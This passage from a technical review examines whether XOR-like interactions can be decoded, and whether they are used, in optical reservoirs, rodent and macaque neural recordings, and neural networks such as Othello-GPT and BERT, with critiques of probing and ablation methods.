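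In *Optically Writable Atomic Vapor Memory as a Substrate for Optical Reservoir Computing*, Robertson, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a device whose memory limited its performance. They stored numbers in eight regions of a caesium vapour by moving atoms into a different state with laser pulses, and read the numbers with a weaker pulse. They converted each input bit into a series of pulses of random strengths. A stored value fell to 37% of its original strength in 230 microseconds as the atoms drifted out of the beam.

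In the best XOR run, each input bit took 12 pulses and about 430 microseconds, long enough for a stored value to fade to about 15% of its strength. The device still got 98% of the XORs right, with a standard deviation of one percentage point over five sets of random pulse strengths. Its *linear memory capacity*, the sum of its capacities for recalling single past inputs, was at most 1.0, while Robertson and colleagues say that delay-line reservoirs routinely reach 10 or more. XOR accuracy was best with even numbers of pulses per bit, which also gave better memory.

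Using more pulses per bit gives the readout more numbers, but it also gives earlier bits more time to fade. Robertson and colleagues pumped for longer, which extended the lifetime to 950 microseconds, but the memory capacity fell to 0.36 because each operation also took longer.

They found that changing the strength of the input pulses from 0.2 to 1.0 times the scale at which the vapour saturates made almost no difference to XOR accuracy. They concluded that saturation contributes little to the computation and that the network's wiring provides enough nonlinearity. This doesn't follow, because the saturation curve is the only nonlinear step in their model. Without it, the representation would be additive and XOR couldn't be read from it, however the regions were connected.

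The weaker setting was also nonlinear. Their curve is proportional to P/(1 + P/P_sat), where P is the stored pulse strength and P_sat is the saturation scale. When two equal pulses add up in one region, the combined response is lower than the sum of the separate responses, by 29% of a single response at 0.2 P_sat and by 67% at P_sat. Either shortfall makes XOR readable if the noise is low enough. The device therefore had enough nonlinearity throughout the tested range, and memory and noise limited performance.

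Robertson and colleagues also measured *kernel rank*, the number of linearly independent responses that a reservoir produces to different inputs. The highest average across the five sets of pulse strengths was 8.8. Like total capacity, kernel rank shows how many independent readouts are possible but not which ones, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that XOR is among them. Noise can also inflate the rank by making responses look independent. Robertson and colleagues suspect this happened here, because their simulation gave a lower rank of 7.8.

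### Majority and parity in random networks

*Optimal Connectivity of Random Boolean Networks for Reservoir Computing* (Vibe, Hubin and Nichele, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about transfer between tasks. Its reservoirs had 512 nodes that were either on or off. Each node followed a random update rule that depended on a few other nodes. The study tested 7,560 designs, with 20 random reservoirs for each, and judged each design by its median accuracy.

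After 10 random bits to erase the starting state, each reservoir received one of the 32,768 possible patterns of 15 bits. Logistic regression then had to report either the majority or the parity of three or five consecutive bits that had ended 5 or 10 steps earlier. It used either the final state of the nodes or the sum of their states over the last 15 steps. Here are the results for five bits, using the best design for each task:

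| Readout | Delay (steps) | Majority | Majority without a reservoir | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 5 | 80% | about 50% | 63% |
| Final state | 10 | 67% | about 50% | at most 57% |
| Summed states | 5 | 85–86% | 71% | 61% |
| Summed states | 10 | 85–86% | 71% | at most 60% |

The 71% score comes from counting the ones in the whole pattern, since a pattern with many ones probably has many in the target window too. Without a reservoir, the parity score was close to chance. Three-bit windows were easier, with scores of up to 91% on majority and 72% on parity.

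Majority tests memory, because a weighted sum of the remembered bits is enough to compute it. Even a reservoir that had lost one of the five bits could give the right majority 81% of the time, but its answers on parity would be no better than chance. High accuracy on majority therefore does not imply that a reservoir can compute parity.

Even the parity scores above chance are far below what a reservoir that reliably computed parity would get. The majority of five bits agrees with their parity in 22 of the 32 possible patterns, so a readout that only computed the majority would get 69% on parity, more than any typical reservoir achieved. Logistic regression is unlikely to learn this rule when all patterns are equally common, so the scores probably do reflect some nonlinear mixing.

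The best way to feed in the bits depended on the task. Vibe and colleagues either overwrote an input node with each new bit or XORed the bit with the node's old value. Overwriting was better for majority by 8 to 17 percentage points with the final-state readout. XORing was better for parity at the shorter delay, by 6 points for five bits and 1 point for three. They suggest XORing helps with parity because the input node then holds the parity of all the bits so far, so the parity of any window is the XOR of two of the node's past values.

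The best average number of connections per node was the same for majority and parity in 26 of the 37 retained comparisons, and it depended mainly on how many nodes received the input. A researcher could therefore use either task to choose this number, but not to choose the input method.

Vibe and colleagues also tried to find the best connectivity without training a readout. They took the rank of the states produced by different inputs and subtracted the rank of the states produced by inputs that ended in the same five bits. With the final-state readout, the connectivity that maximized this difference gave accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the best. With summed states and few input nodes, its accuracy on majority was 3.1 points below the best. They concluded that this measure doesn't replace training a readout. The measure has the same value for every task, so it could not have predicted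 the gap between majority and parity.

Among the 20 reservoirs with the same design, the best was 6 to 28 points more accurate than the median. Some reservoirs reached 100% on parity even though their design's median was about 51%, and Vibe and colleagues could not explain why. An experimenter who built only one reservoir and happened to get one of these could easily conclude that the design was good when the result was due to luck.

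### What different test sets can show

Most physical reservoirs exist as a single device, and the size of the test set limits what a score can show about it. Wang and colleagues also tested their photonic chip on delayed XOR. A computer supplied the memory by feeding photon statistics from each step back into the next. Unregularised linear regression, trained on 99 samples, classified 48 of 49 test samples correctly.

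Nazarudeen, Ortín and Argyris (2026), in *Spatiotemporal computing for temporal nonlinear tasks using few-mode fiber and SOA nonlinearity*, used a far larger test set. They sent 7-bit sequences through an optical fibre in which light travels along several paths at different speeds, so that pulses from different bits overlap. This gives the output a short memory without any feedback. They trained unregularised logistic regression on 2,000 sequences and tested it on 5,000. The table adds the atomic vapour for comparison and gives exact binomial 95% intervals:

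| Device | Readout | Test samples | Errors | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic chip | Linear regression | 49 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.9% |
| Atomic vapour | Ridge regression | 300 | 6 | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| Optical fibre | Logistic regression | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0005% to 0.11% |

(The six errors for the vapour correspond to its average error rate of 2% on a single test set of 300.)

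Forty-nine test samples are enough to rule out an additive representation. A readout using the OR rule on equally common cells would get at least 48 of 49 right only about once in 76,000 tries. But 49 samples are too few to rank the chip against the vapour, because the chip's true error rate could be well below or well above the vapour's 2%. In a separate memory test, the chip provided 152 features. If the XOR readout used as many, it could have fitted any labels for the 99 training samples, so the test samples would be the only evidence.

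The interval for the fibre is too optimistic because it describes the best of 64 alignments of the input light, which Nazarudeen and colleagues identified by test error. Such selection can inflate measured performance. When Vibe and colleagues chose the best designs on one set of reservoirs and measured them on another, accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 to 10.5 percentage points for designs with up to 64 input nodes.

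The fibre results also show how little one XOR score predicts about another. One readout used the light directly, another used light that had passed through an optical amplifier whose gain saturates, and a third combined the two. Each entry gives the lowest error, with the number of alignments out of 64 that had an error of at most 1% in brackets:

| Readout | Features | XOR of bits 7 and 4 | XOR of bits 7 and 3 | Parity of bits 7, 6 and 5 |
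|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 36 | 0.2% (14) | 1.0% (1) | 9.0% (0) |
| Amplifier | 36 | 0.04% (17) | 0.6% (1) | 3.8% (0) |
| Both | 72 | 0.02% (40) | 0.4% (7) | 0.8% (3) |

With both readouts combined, moving one of the bits one step further back reduced the number of good alignments from 40 to 7. The operation was the same but required a longer memory.

The direct readout illustrates the gap between XOR and parity. A light detector measures the square of the total light wave. The square of a sum contains products of pairs, such as the 2*ab* in (*a* + *b*)², but no products of three different bits. An ideal detector would therefore produce the representation that makes all pairwise XORs readable but limits accuracy on three-bit parity to 87.5%. The measured accuracy was 91%, so some other part of the apparatus presumably added a little nonlinearity. The saturating amplifier can provide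 the missing three-way products, which fits its larger benefit on parity.

Nazarudeen and colleagues also tested whether combining the readouts helped only because it doubled the number of features. They used two of the four measurement positions from each readout, which brought the number of features back to 36, and still found lower errors than with either readout alone at most alignments. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because they used validation data to choose the best of 36 possible selections of positions for each alignment, while each single readout had only one version.

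The number of features also matters because a linear readout with enough features can fit almost any labelling of a small set of patterns. Seven bits form only 128 patterns, so the 5,000 test sequences repeat each one about 39 times, and the training data contain the same patterns. By Cover's formula, a linear readout with 72 features in general position can reproduce about 94% of all possible labellings of 128 points. With 36 features, the share is below one in a million. Neighbouring samples of the light signal overlap, so the effective number of features is lower than 72. Even so, much of the combined readout's success could come from its ability to fit almost any labels, and the test would not reveal this because it contains no new patterns. Vibe and colleagues avoided the problem by using different patterns for training and testing. The fibre experiment could do the same by training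 on half of the 128 patterns, chosen so that every combination of the target bits still occurs, and testing on the other half.

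## What does XOR decoding from brain recordings show?

A decoder trained on brain recordings is not part of the brain, so its success raises the same doubts as a probe's success on a language model. Recordings from animals are also harder to interpret because an animal combining two cues may at the same time expect a reward, prepare a movement or change its pace, and any of these can coincide with the XOR.

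### Mixed selectivity

A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if its firing depends on more than one variable. The mixing is linear if the effects add up, so that blue raises the firing rate by the same amount for squares and diamonds. It is nonlinear if the response to colour depends on the shape, as it does for h₃ in the first table. Only nonlinear mixing contributes to the interaction vector. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues with the term and reserves it for the nonlinear kind, because linear mixing lacks the same advantages.

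In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti and colleagues studied prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two images. They estimated dimensionality from the number of ways a linear decoder could divide the task's conditions into two classes. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that this number grows exponentially with dimensionality, and that nonlinear mixing, unlike linear mixing, raises it. Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality was high on correct trials and collapsed on error trials. This links the mixing to behaviour, but doesn't show that the collapse caused the errors.

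Nonlinear mixing arises easily. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a simulated reservoir showed a significant interaction between two task variables. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that fixed random connections explain only part of the mixing in prefrontal recordings. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found more nonlinearly mixed neurons in the prefrontal than in the parietal cortex of macaques. Johnston and colleagues report mixing even where it allows no linear decoding useful for behaviour, so finding it is weak evidence that the brain needs to compute an XOR.

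Counting nonlinearly mixed neurons doesn't show that the XOR is readable either. If the neurons that respond to colour all do so twice as strongly when the shape is a square, they are all nonlinearly mixed. But the four combinations of colour and shape form the trapezium described earlier, so a linear decoder can't read the XOR.

### Mice that combine a memory with a visible cue

In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice ran through a virtual corridor with black or white walls. After a gap of about 1.2 seconds, they saw black walls on one side and white walls on the other, and had to turn towards the colour they remembered. The rewarded side was the XOR of the first colour and the later layout. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly on about 90% of trials.

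The researchers used calcium imaging, which films a fluorescent marker that brightens when neurons are active. Some neurons responded only to the remembered colour and others only to the layout. Mixed neurons, which responded to both, mostly preferred one of the four combinations and were about six times as active for it as for the others. Very few neurons responded only to the rewarded side.

The study's *nonlinearity index* is the size of a neuron's entry in the interaction vector, divided by its total activity over the four combinations. A neuron with an activity of 6 for one combination and 1 for each of the others has an index of (6 − 1 − 1 + 1)/9 = 0.56, close to the reported average of just under 0.6. A linear decoder can find the reward side by adding the activity of neurons that prefer the two "reward on the left" combinations and subtracting the activity of those that prefer the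 other two. It can't do this with neurons that respond to only one cue. However, the neurons classed as responding to one cue had average indices of 0.25 and 0.32, against 0.20 for shuffled trials, so some of them may have weak interactions that a linear decoder could use in a large population.

With a nonlinear decoder, the researchers could also decode the rewarded side from the single-cue neurons. Decoding from the mixed neurons was still more accurate in three of the four areas examined, although there were no more of them. The difference largely remained after the researchers shuffled the trials to remove correlated noise.

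The reason is that a decoder of single-cue neurons has to make two readings. It gets the XOR right if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its accuracy is

p² + (1 − p)².

If a decoder reads each of two cues correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the XOR computed from those two readings is correct with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% at p = 0.9 and 68% at p = 0.8. With mixed neurons, which respond to combinations of the cues, a decoder can read the XOR directly in one step. In simulations with equal numbers of neurons, decoding from the mixed population was more accurate for the XOR but less accurate for each cue separately than decoding from neurons that each responded to one cue.

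On correct trials, the mouse chooses the rewarded side, so an XOR decoder might be detecting a planned turn. Error trials can distinguish these possibilities because a signal for the chosen side would reverse, while a signal for the rewarded side would stay the same. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in spatial memory, the XOR information per neuron instead fell by 86% on error trials. The brain may have failed to combine the cues, but a mix of the two signals could also explain the drop, because they would partly cancel.

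The study offers some evidence of a failure to combine them. XOR information was lower on error trials even when the neurons had represented the remembered colour equally well just beforehand. It also appeared before the mice began to turn, and the analysis accounted for running speed and direction. These results don't fully rule out an early plan to turn. A stronger control would delay the choice by showing the mice which movement means "left" only after the XOR could be decoded.

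The researchers also imaged untrained mice that ran through the same maze and got a reward without having to choose a side. Their neurons carried much less XOR information, and the nonlinearity index of their few mixed neurons was only 0.27. This is evidence against the idea that the interaction is just visual adaptation to the first colour, but it could still be a choice signal, because the untrained mice had no choice to make.

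### Macaques learning an XOR from scratch

Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques, starting with the first session of the task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. They received a reward for blue squares and green diamonds. The shapes also varied in width, which did not affect the reward. Over time, the monkeys more often looked away before the end of unrewarded trials, which shows that they were learning the rule.

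The researchers divided the sessions into four stages and compared linear decoding in the first and last. P is the probability of so large a fall if learning had no effect:

| What the decoder reads | Change from first to last stage | P |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Fell | 0.029 |
| Shape | Fell | below 0.001 |
| Width | Fell | 0.032 |
| XOR of colour and shape | No significant fall | 0.813 |
| Average over 35 dichotomies | Fell | 0.01 |

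The 35 dichotomies are the ways to divide the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two groups of four. Their average accuracy is the study's measure of shattering dimensionality. The fall in this average is not independent of the other results, because all but one of the dichotomies depend at least partly on something other than the XOR of colour and shape.

In the first stage, the neurons' preferences for colour, shape and XOR looked random. By the last stage, the population had moved from a representation with *a*, *b* and *ab* (in the dichotomy notation above) towards one in which only *ab*, the XOR, is strong. A researcher who trained only an XOR decoder would have missed this change, because XOR can be decoded from both representations.

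If only the XOR matters, a code dominated by it is better because it separates the two XOR classes more for the same total activity. Suppose that colour, shape and XOR each account for a third of the squared activity and lie at right angles to each other. Giving all of the squared activity to the XOR would move the two XOR classes √3, or about 1.7, times as far apart. Johnston and colleagues' argument for mixed codes applies to a different goal, keeping all four pictures distinct.

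Wójcik and colleagues found that artificial networks with a strong penalty on firing rates also ended up encoding only the XOR. But these networks received the XOR as an input, so they can help explain which variables remain encoded after learning, but not how neurons compute the XOR.

The finding that XOR decoding stayed the same is less certain. Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, analysed the same neurons but compared the first half of the sessions with the second. They found a significant rise in XOR decoding and no significant change in shape decoding. Colour decoding fell only in the period before the shape appeared. A one-sided test for a fall, like the one in the table, cannot detect a rise, so the two results don't contradict each other. The loss of width information is more certain because it appeared in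 both analyses.

Wójcik and colleagues also trained decoders on some combinations and tested them on others, and found that XOR decoding transferred much better after learning. A decoder trained only on blue pictures learns a mixture of XOR and shape, as did the earlier probes whose training data held one feature fixed. By the same formula, it performs at chance on green pictures if XOR and shape are equally salient, and keeps 80% of its margin if XOR is three times as salient. Transfer can therefore improve because the shape signal weakens or because the XOR signal strengthens.

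The researchers moved the electrodes before each session, so they recorded different neurons in each stage. They then pooled neurons from different sessions as if they had recorded them together. Pooling removes the noise that neurons share on a given trial, which may make decoding look more accurate than it would be with neurons recorded simultaneously.

The fall in dimensionality seems to conflict with the results of Rigotti and colleagues, who linked high dimensionality to correct behaviour. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys saw the whole task from the start and had only one rule to learn, whereas other experiments teach tasks in parts or switch between rules, which may favour a code that keeps more information. But the mice also had a single rule, and their mixed neurons still preferred individual combinations after months of training.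 Since the experiments differed in species, brain area and required response, training on one rule may not be enough to produce a code dominated by the XOR.

### When the XOR predicts the reward

In the macaque experiment, the XOR of colour and shape determined the reward on every trial. A decoder trained on the XOR may therefore be detecting how strongly the monkey expects a reward. Stroud and colleagues excluded the reward period from their analysis because of this one-to-one relationship, but a trained monkey can expect the reward as soon as it sees the shape. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge that signals for expected reward or movement preparation could explain the improved transfer of XOR decoding. They moved each monkey to a second experiment only after it had shown a robust reward-prediction signal.

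Better statistical methods can't solve this problem, because each combination of colour and shape always has the same scheduled reward. As a result, no trials have the same XOR value but different rewards to compare.

The XOR was readable in the first stage, before the monkeys had learned the rule well, but this stage pooled several sessions of at least 801 trials each, so they had time to start learning. The first few dozen trials of the first session would better test whether the XOR is readable before learning, although they might be too few to train a decoder.

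The second experiment added two colours, pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as blue and green. Two binary variables now describe the four colours: the *set* (old or new) and the *context* (which shape the colour pairs with for a reward). Wójcik and colleagues analysed the period when only the colour was visible. The monkey couldn't predict the reward then, because each colour led to a reward with one shape and not with the other.

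Over learning, decoding accuracy fell for the set and for the XOR of set and context, but did not change significantly for the context. Decoders trained on the context in one set also became better at decoding it in the other. This is good evidence that learning removes irrelevant information and aligns old and new cues even when expected reward can't explain these changes.

It is weaker evidence about the XOR of colour and shape, which still determined the reward once the shape appeared. The XOR of set and context didn't predict the reward, but decoding it doesn't require neurons to combine two separate cues, because it is another way of dividing four colours into two pairs. Even a neuron that responds only to pink contributes to the decoding.

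Decoding of the XOR of colour and shape transferred between the old and new colours as early as the first stage of the second experiment. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the transfer was easy because both stimulus sets used the same shapes. An expected-reward signal would explain the transfer equally well. The monkeys adapted to the new colours faster than they had to the original ones, and the same reward signal could apply to both sets as soon as the monkeys knew the rule.

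The best control in the paper comes from an older data set, in which four monkeys had to report whether two shapes matched. This task is an XOR with the class names swapped. Wójcik and colleagues compared recordings from before and after training and again found that the neural code shifted towards one dominated by the XOR. Expected reward alone can't explain this shift, because the monkeys got the same reward for a correct answer whether or not the shapes matched.

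Even with equal rewards, a decoder could be reading preparation for a movement, so the XOR must also be decodable before the animal can know which movement to make. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that a decoder could read a "same or different" decision about two numbers from the prefrontal cortex before any intent to act, and that the decision code generalised to new pairs of numbers. In the original macaque task, experimenters could also reverse the rewards after training. An XOR signal would then keep its sign, while an expected-reward signal would switch as the monkeys learned the new rule.

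### Variables that nobody recorded

Expected reward is one variable that can make neurons appear to combine two cues. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the general problem in a simulation. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit encoded the position of only one object. But if an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third would appear to have mixed selectivity for those two.

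Not every such case produces an apparent XOR. Imagine a neuron that fires ten spikes when an unrecorded variable *c* is present and none otherwise. Its average response depends on how often *c* occurs in each cell:

| How often *c* occurs in 00, 10, 01, 11 | Average spikes | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40%, 60% | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 80% | 2, 2, 2, 8 | 6 |

In the first row, the neuron appears to mix *a* and *b* linearly, which doesn't help an XOR decoder. In the second row, the neuron appears selective for one combination, like the mixed neurons in the mice, although it responds to neither cue.

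If the experimenter assigns the cues at random, a variable fixed before the trial can be correlated with them only by chance. Randomisation does not prevent correlations with variables that the cues influence, such as arousal, eye movements or the expectation of a reward. Researchers need to record these variables and test whether the interaction remains among trials with the same value of *c*. This requires each value of *c* to occur in all four cells. If *c* always coincides with the XOR, as the reward did for the macaques, only a different experiment can separate the two.

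### Correlated behaviour

In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) imaged the hippocampus of 16 freely exploring mice and compared each neuron's activity with 17 behavioural variables, including position, speed and contact with objects. At first, 1,480 neurons appeared selective for two or more variables. After the researchers accounted for correlations between the variables, 868 remained, a reduction of 41.4%.

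Much of this reduction came from rules the researchers set in advance. For example, freezing is a kind of rest, and walking and running are defined by speed, so a neuron should not be counted as encoding both variables in such a pair. Where no rule applied and the variables were related, Pospelov and colleagues measured whether each variable still provided information about the neuron once the other was known. In 92.7% of these 260 pairs, both did. The 41.4% therefore largely measures how often overlapping descriptions of behaviour lead to double counting, and it can't be applied directly to experiments with two independently chosen cues.

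Some neurons were probably still misclassified as mixed after the correction. Among simulated neurons with only one true selectivity, 4.5% still appeared mixed, compared with 11.2% of the selective neurons in the recordings. If the simulation is realistic and the method misses no truly mixed neurons, only about 7% of the selective neurons are truly mixed. The correction also accounts only for measured variables, and it can miss relationships that unfold over several seconds.

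Neither count measures how often an apparent XOR comes from behaviour, because a neuron can be selective for two variables without any interaction between them. To find out, researchers would have to include the measured movements in a model of each neuron's activity and check whether the interaction between the cues remains. The mouse navigation study did this for running. The model also needs to allow for nonlinear effects of movement, since a neuron that responds only above a certain speed could otherwise appear to combine the cues.

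Calcium fluorescence and behaviour both change gradually, so neighbouring moments are not independent observations. In simulations by Pospelov and colleagues, only 6% to 13% of the relationships found by standard tests that don't correct for this were real, compared with 5% for random guessing. A control that shifts the neural recording in time relative to the behaviour gives a better estimate of chance, because it breaks the link between the two but keeps their slow changes.

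## Does the network use the XOR that a probe reads?

A probe's weights come from the researcher's labels, while the next layer's weights come from the network's own training, so the two can depend on different directions in the activity. Suppose the layer after the three-unit example has nonzero weights only on h₁ and h₂. A probe could read the XOR perfectly from the three units, but the network would not use it, because setting h₃ to zero for every picture would not change the output.

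Small networks must have many directions that don't affect their output. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that a network with two outputs can depend on at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, however many units that layer has. This argument doesn't apply to language models, which have more possible next words than dimensions, so finding out whether a language model uses the XOR requires an intervention.

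### Three ways to test use

Three interventions are common. *Removal*, or ablation, subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along a chosen direction. *Steering* adds a fixed amount along that direction. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, and can be limited to the part along one direction.

The effect of steering along a direction depends on how sensitive the output is to that direction, while the effect of removing the direction also depends on how much the activity normally varies along it. If the network represents the XOR only faintly, the steering needed to change the output may shift the activity far more than the XOR itself ever does.

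All three have side effects if the XOR's direction overlaps with those of *a* and *b*. With the features and the XOR *x* coded as ±1, let the activity be

*a*·u_a + *b*·u_b + *x*·u_x,

where u_x is a quarter of the interaction vector with its sign flipped. Suppose *a* is ten times as salient as the XOR and the cosine between u_a and u_x is 0.1. Along u_x, the activity then varies as much with *a* as with the XOR, so any damage from removing this direction could be due to either. Checking that a probe can still read *a* afterwards wouldn't reveal the problem, because u_a keeps 99.5% of its length.

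Researchers who know each input's cell can avoid this by subtracting only *x*·u_x, as in the control for nonlinear probes, which leaves the average effects of *a* and *b* intact. Subtracting twice as much gives each input the wrong XOR but the right features. No real input has this combination, so researchers can use it to test whether the output follows the XOR or the features.

Even a clean subtraction can change the output of a network that does not use the XOR. If later layers read *a* along u_a, and u_x overlaps with u_a, the XOR slightly distorts their reading of *a*. Subtracting the XOR removes this distortion, so performance should stay the same or improve a little. If the network needs the XOR, performance should get worse.

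Patching has a different difficulty. Two inputs with different XORs always differ in exactly one of the two features, so the exchange may transfer part of that feature too. However, inputs that differ in both features have the same XOR, and these provide a control:

| The two inputs differ in | Their XORs | What the exchange transfers |
|---|---|---|
| *a* only | Differ | The XOR and any overlap with *a* |
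| *b* only | Differ | The XOR and any overlap with *b* |
| Both | Are the same | Only the overlaps |

If the output depends on the XOR alone, it should change in the first two rows but not in the third. The control should include exchanges both between 00 and 11 and between 10 and 01, because the two overlaps can cancel in one of these pairs.

### Editing Othello-GPT's board

The best-known interventions on a probed representation were done on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts legal Othello moves. Li and colleagues made two sets of 1,000 test cases, one with positions that legal play can reach and one with positions that it can't. Each case had a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. They adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe classified the square as having the new state, then had the network predict the next move.

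If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure but a simpler edit. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. The table gives the average number of errors per case:

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
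|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear probe, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear direction, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear direction, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Linear direction, undoing a flip | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Each wrong move counts twice because it also takes the place of a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong moves in a hundred positions. The result for unreachable positions is especially convincing because the network can't have seen them in training. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results from a much smaller network, with four layers of one attention head each.

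Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in succession, because later layers also receive information from before the edit. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and this stopped only after they repeated the edit in later layers. The same could happen to an XOR, which later layers can recompute from *a* and *b*. So a single-layer edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the XOR.

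The edits also don't show that the network uses the label the probe was trained on. Li and colleagues' probe classified discs as black or white. But the player to move is fixed in any one position, so turning a black disc white is the same edit as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. Nanda and colleagues' edit is better evidence about the label, because the "mine" direction is the same whichever player is to move. An intervention on any XOR likewise has to cover both values of *b*.

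Nanda and colleagues found one sign that the network doesn't rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler computations may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation in 1,000 late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors per case. A network can evidently use a representation and also have another way to reach the same answer.

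### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied the removal test to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations of its last layer.

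They added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the word-prediction step, to see whether the loss of that property explained the damage. These are the results when the word to be predicted was visible in the input:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
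|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly. Probes could read phrase boundaries with far better accuracy than the 59% expected from always guessing the most common answer, but removing the boundary information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The boundary information was slightly useful when they hid the word, as in BERT's training. Removing it then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared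 with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

The large effects in the table are less reliable than the null results. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 directions from a layer with only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original method with two narrower ones. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the class averages. LEACE is a method with a proof that it removes all linear information about the label. The table gives the share of words BERT still got right, with the result for random directions in brackets:

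| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech (fine) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In two of the three cases, the original method did more harm when it removed random directions than when it removed the property. The narrower methods show that BERT uses all three properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. For grammatical relations, the loss shrinks from 85 points to 15 or 7. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries.

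The original method would be a particularly bad choice for an XOR. Even after it removes the interaction, a probe can still score 75% on equally common cells by using the OR rule, so the method might go on to remove *a* or *b* as well. The resulting damage would not show whether the network uses the XOR. Mean projection on equal cells removes only the direction of the interaction vector, but the overlap problem remains.

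The random control also needs adjusting. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually carries a tiny share of the variation, while a direction found from labels may carry much more. A fairer control would remove a direction that carries as much variation as the XOR direction but is unrelated to the XOR.

### Features that feed the probe or the output

Removing a direction shows whether it matters, but not which parts of the network produce it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces this for probes on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It replaces part of each layer's computation with a sparse approximation, in which only a few features are active at a time, and follows the influence of these features forward through the network. One graph shows the features that contribute to a probe's score, and another shows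 those that contribute to the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word).

They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or those that appeared in both. Each entry gives the change in the probe's score, followed by how often the next token changed:

| Model and concept | Original score | Only in probe's graph | Only in output's graph | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
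| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2; 0% | −0.7; 100% | −66.0; 38% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0; 25% | −0.03; 100% | −38.9; 67% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.53; 0% | about 0; 100% | +0.24; 78% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | about 0; 0% | −0.02; 100% | −0.03; 17% |

Removing the probe-only features for toxicity cut Gemma's toxicity score by 60% without changing any next token, so much of what a probe reads can be irrelevant to what the model writes next. The results don't support the stronger conclusion of Palit and colleagues that separate mechanisms represent a concept and generate text. The shared features mattered even more to Gemma's toxicity score, and removing them often changed the token. For truthfulness, removing even the probe-only features changed a quarter of Gemma's tokens, and in Llama it had no effect on the truthfulness score.

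The separation also results partly from the method, which sorts features by whether they influence the output and then shows that those without influence have little effect. A feature that doesn't change the most likely next token could still change the probabilities of other tokens or affect later text.

None of the concepts in the study was an XOR, but the same method could target an XOR probe to test whether the XOR is a by-product. If the features that feed the probe, such as phrases that happen to correlate with both *a* and *b*, also serve other purposes in the model, the XOR is probably a by-product.

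### Recovered features that do nothing when removed

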